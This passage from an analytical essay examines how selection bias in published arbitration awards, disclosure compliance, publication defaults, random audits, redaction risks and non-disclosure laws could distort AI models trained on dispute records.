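Later studies find that some repeat employers have an advantage but differ on its cause. Social Science Space (2016) summarises a study of 2,802 AAA awards that found both of Colvin's effects again. *Employment Arbitration After the Revolution* (Horton and Chandrasekher, 2016) found an advantage only for the employers that arbitrated most, and none from meeting the same arbitrator again. Employees won 18% of the 1,082 awards in its data.

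The same two researchers then tested whether repeat employers win more because they settle the cases they would lose. In *Arbitration Nation* (Chandrasekher and Horton, 2019), they examined 40,775 cases from four providers. The AAA's heaviest repeat employers had a settlement rate 10.3 percentage points lower than employers with a single case, yet they won more often. Chandrasekher and Horton took this as evidence against the settlement explanation.

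An employer's settlement rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because the outcomes of the remaining cases depend on which claims the employer settles. Suppose two employers each face 100 claims, 40 of them good, and arbitrators always decide correctly. The first employer settles 60 claims at random, which leaves 16 good claims among 40, so employees win 40% of the awards. The second settles 50 claims, 35 of them good, which leaves 5 good claims among 50, so employees win 10%. The second employer wins more often despite settling fewer claims because it settles more of the good ones.

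Other work suggests that the type of employer matters more than the experience it gains in arbitration. *Beyond Repeat Players*, a study of employment awards in the securities industry, found that experienced and inexperienced parties had different results, but that gaining experience made no significant difference to a party's results except in civil rights cases. *Privatized Justice* (Wintman, 2021), an undergraduate thesis on AAA cases from 2012 to 2018, found that the largest employers did better, but found no evidence that this advantage was unique to arbitration.

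The best evidence that companies gain by choosing arbitrators comes from FINRA, where researchers had much more data. *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2025) studied about 5,000 disputes between customers and financial advisers. FINRA draws up a random list of arbitrators, and each side strikes some names. Industry-friendly arbitrators were 50% more likely to be chosen than consumer-friendly ones, which shouldn't happen if both sides know the arbitrators equally well. For some cases, the researchers also had the full lists, which showed that firms were better than customers at striking arbitrators who would have ruled against them.

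Arbitrators earn money only when the parties select them, so they also have a reason to favour the side that knows their record. Egan and colleagues modelled how arbitrators compete to be selected, and estimated that choosing them without the parties' input would raise the average award by 8% of the sum claimed, or about $60,000. About 40% of that increase would come from arbitrators no longer competing.

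These disputes involve investors, so the size of the effect may be different for workers. But they show that publishing every award doesn't make the awards a good standard. If Egan and colleagues are right, an AI model trained on every award would still learn to award consumers too little.

### How well providers obey

A disclosure rule can create its own selection bias if only some institutions follow it. The California Assembly's *AB 802* (2014), an analysis of a bill to strengthen the state's disclosure law, reported that about half of the arbitration companies that seemed to be operating in California had posted none of the required data. None of the companies that did post data complied fully, and 90% left out the amount of the claim. Most published unsortable text files, some listing nearly 80,000 cases. Only two studies had used the data in ten years.

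The industry replied that the big providers matter most. *Do Arbitration Organizations Comply with California Disclosure Laws?* (Ware, 2014) quotes an industry lobbyist who said that three organisations handled about 95% of the state's consumer arbitrations and that all three complied. The claim about compliance seems overstated, given the Assembly's findings, but most cases could still appear in the data even if most small providers ignored the law. The missing cases could still matter a good deal, because the AAA reportedly refuses consumer cases that don't meet its fairness standards, and a business it turned away could move to a provider that publishes nothing.

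California amended its arbitration reporting law in 2014 to require a sortable format. A 2017 count, summarised in Public Citizen's *Report Finds Some Arbitration Providers Not Complying with California Arbitration Reporting Law*, found 32 firms that appeared to offer consumer arbitration. Only 11 met the main requirements, and three of those complied fully. Actual compliance may be slightly better, because 12 of the other firms said the law didn't apply to them, and the remaining nine didn't reply and may have closed.

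Even the best disclosure reports have errors. In the American Arbitration Association (AAA) data that Horton and Chandrasekher used, 56% of entries listed the employee's claim amount as zero. Resnik and colleagues found 42 consumer cases in which the data showed an award to the consumer but named the business as the winner. AAA staff confirmed that the business had won. The AAA also removes data after five years, so the Yale Law School library keeps an archive.

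A developer would also need to look for groups of related claims. Chandrasekher and Horton found that one law firm filed 1,354 employment cases against the department store Macy's on a single day. Counting them as 1,354 separate conflicts would give one company's practices far too much weight.

### What happens when nobody answers

Many rules let the parties refuse publication, so a great deal depends on what happens when they don't reply. Suppose an institution sends each side a card asking about publication. One in ten parties agrees, one in ten objects, and the rest ignore the card. If silence means refusal, both sides have to agree, and the institution can publish

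0.1 × 0.1 = 1%

of its awards. If silence means consent, it can publish every award to which neither side objects, or

0.9 × 0.9 = 81%.

The parties' wishes are the same in both cases. (The calculation assumes that one side's reply doesn't affect the other's.)

American labour arbitration used both defaults in the late 1970s and early 1980s. The Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service, a government agency that supplied lists of arbitrators, treated silence as consent to publication. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) treated it as refusal in private-sector cases and consent in public-sector ones. Of the published dismissal awards with a known source that Stieber and colleagues studied, 85% came from the federal agency and 10% from the AAA. But the AAA had supplied 65% of all the Michigan dismissal awards they obtained for 1979.

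The default probably explains part of that reversal. Stieber and colleagues also point out that Michigan's employers and unions seem to have preferred the AAA, that the AAA's awards often reached the publishers six months late, and that the AAA sent them only the few awards it was publishing itself. About half of its Michigan cases came from the public sector, where parties who didn't respond were already treated as consenting, and most of those awards stayed unpublished too. A good default therefore needs someone with a duty to release the awards promptly.

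Treating silence as consent can leave fewer awards missing but make the missing ones less representative. The 19% of awards that someone blocked in the example might be the most embarrassing ones. Still, if we know that 19% are missing, our estimate of any share of the total can't be wrong by more than 19 percentage points. With 99% missing, we can learn almost nothing from the published awards unless we know how the parties selected them.

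### A random audit of the unseen files

A disclosure rule can reveal a lot about private disputes without publishing any of them. In the earlier example of 1,000 complaints, the public could read 280, of which 40 were well founded. Because the other 720 were hidden, the share of all 1,000 that were well founded could be anywhere from 4% to 76%.

Now suppose an auditor draws 100 of the 720 hidden files at random, reads them in confidence, and finds that 50 are well founded. The best estimate is that half of all the hidden complaints are well founded, which makes 360. Adding the 40 published ones gives 400 out of 1,000, or 40%. The margin of error for the hidden files is

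1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) ≈ 0.098,

or about 10 percentage points. Hidden files make up 72% of the total, so the margin for all complaints is

0.72 × 0.098 ≈ 0.07.

The audit has narrowed a 72-point range to about 7 points either side of 40%. It also estimates the two publication rates that a developer needs to reweight the published cases.

The auditor has to choose the files, because an employer asked to supply 100 typical grievances could pick the ones it handled best. The auditor needs a complete list to choose from, so employers would have to keep a register of grievances. Employers also can't have the right to withhold files, because refusals can add more uncertainty than a small sample does. If they withheld 30 of the 100 files and half of the other 70 were well founded, the hidden share could be anywhere from 35% to 65%, even before allowing for sampling error, and the overall share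 could be anywhere from 29% to 51%.

Someone must also decide what "well founded" means. Two auditors could read each file separately, and the report could include how often they disagreed. If they disagreed about a quarter of the files, the 7-point margin would give a false sense of precision.

An audit also misses disputes that never produced a file. Resnik and colleagues found that about 90 people a year took AT&T to arbitration through the AAA between 2009 and 2019, when AT&T had between 85 and 165 million wireless customers. Most customers with a complaint presumably did something else or nothing. A survey like the one by Acas is a better way to count such conflicts in workplaces.

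A 2017 rule by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau would have required companies to submit claims and awards from arbitrations over financial products, but Congress overturned it before they had to comply. A labour inspectorate or a body like Acas could collect records of internal grievances, though either would need new powers and staff.

An audit of this kind improves a model's estimates but gives it no examples of how people resolved the complaints. To provide some, the auditor could ask for permission to release some of the files, ideally with both sides' original accounts and the decision letter. The released files would no longer be a random sample, but the auditor would know how they differed from the rest.

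### Redaction and privacy

Colleagues can often recognise someone in a decision without a name, and strangers may be able to as well. Suppose a redacted decision describes a warehouse supervisor in Yorkshire who missed a promotion after a long illness. If Yorkshire has 5,000 warehouse supervisors, one in 50 had a long illness that year and one in 20 applied for promotion, then

5,000 × 1/50 × 1/20 = 5

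people fit the description. (The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that illness doesn't affect who applies.) A determined journalist could always have searched for those five people. Current AI agents can search company websites, professional profiles and local news, then repeat the search for thousands of decisions at little cost. How often they would find the right person is uncertain, but institutions can no longer count on nobody bothering.

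Two disclosures that are each safe alone can identify someone when combined. A redacted award might include its date and a sum of $36,412. California's statistics list the employer's name, the closing date and the sum awarded, so a single matching row would reveal the employer. The worker might then be easy to find. Rounding the sums and publishing only the year would make matching harder, but would also make the data less useful to researchers. Institutions could also restrict the full text to approved researchers, as the Cambridge Law Corpus does, and publish only the totals.

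Some people who have suffered harassment want privacy more than they want anyone to learn from their case. A rule can let them decide, but if people with the most serious complaints are the most likely to ask for secrecy, a model trained on the remaining cases will underestimate how serious harassment complaints tend to be. An auditor could still count the withheld cases by type.

People named in public records may want to be removed from them. The SEC's *Request to amend Financial Industry Regulatory Authority ("FINRA") Rules 12904 and 13904* is a petition to let FINRA stop publishing expunged awards and redact identifying details. If the expunged awards mostly concern complaints that turned out to be false, removing them would make customers' complaints look stronger than they are. Redacting the brokers' names instead would protect them and keep the cases in the public record.

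### How parties could avoid publication

Publication gives companies another reason to settle. Earlier, an Ohio employer facing a 40% chance of losing $100,000, with legal costs of $25,000, was willing to pay up to $65,000 to avoid a hearing. If publicity about the case would cost it another $20,000 whatever the result, it will pay up to

0.40 × $100,000 + $25,000 + $20,000 = $85,000.

Settling may be good for the worker, but it could also remove the case from the published awards. The employers with most to fear from publicity will settle most readily, so a rule that covers only awards may miss the cases it was meant to expose. California's law partly avoids this by requiring arbitration providers to report settled cases too, though not their terms.

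At FINRA, a firm can also usually prevent a written explanation of the decision by not requesting one, because arbitrators must explain only if both sides ask. They may still choose to do so. Even an explained decision need only give general reasons, without legal authorities or a damages calculation. The chair of the panel gets an extra $400 for writing an explained decision.

FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-06* (2026) invited comments on its arbitration rules until May 2026. According to Bressler's *FINRA Seeks Feedback on Modernizing Its Arbitration Forum*, a law firm's summary, FINRA is considering whether to require explained decisions in some or all cases, and how that would affect delays and the recruitment of arbitrators. Requiring reasons would make the awards much more useful for training. But arbitrators who know the public will read their reasons may write more cautiously and leave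 out the sympathy or doubt that influenced them.

### Limits on non-disclosure agreements

Lawmakers in both countries have recently restricted agreements that stop workers from talking. In the United States, the federal Speak Out Act of 2022 covers only clauses that people signed before a dispute over sexual harassment or assault arose, so it doesn't affect confidentiality in a later settlement.

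Some states go further. Since 2022, a settlement in California generally can't stop a worker from disclosing the facts of a filed claim of workplace harassment, discrimination or retaliation. It can keep the sum secret, and it can protect the worker's identity if the worker asks. Washington State's law also covers complaints that never led to a formal claim. New York lets a settlement keep the facts of such complaints confidential if the person who complained prefers it.

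American courts disagree about confidentiality clauses in arbitration agreements. Resnik and colleagues describe an AT&T clause that barred customers from revealing even that an arbitration had taken place. Washington's Supreme Court refused to enforce it in 2008 because it "unreasonably favors repeat players." The company would know about every case, while each customer would know only about their own. A federal appeals court had accepted a nearly identical clause from another telephone company in 2004.

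In England and Wales, agreements made since October 2025 can't stop victims of crime from telling certain people about the crime, including the police, lawyers, support services and close family. The rule doesn't cover telling the public. The Employment Rights Act 2025 is much broader, and voids any agreement between an employer and a worker in Great Britain that would stop the worker from speaking about harassment or discrimination, or about how the employer responded. Ministers set the start date and can exempt some agreements, for instance where the worker wants confidentiality.

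These laws permit people to speak but don't require anyone to publish a record. If the supervisor in Leeds settled a disability discrimination claim, the new Act could allow her to describe it on a forum, and her post might later be used to train a model. The promotion scores, the interview notes and the manager's version would stay in the employer's file. Restricting non-disclosure agreements may therefore give models more one-sided accounts, unless another rule opens some of the files.
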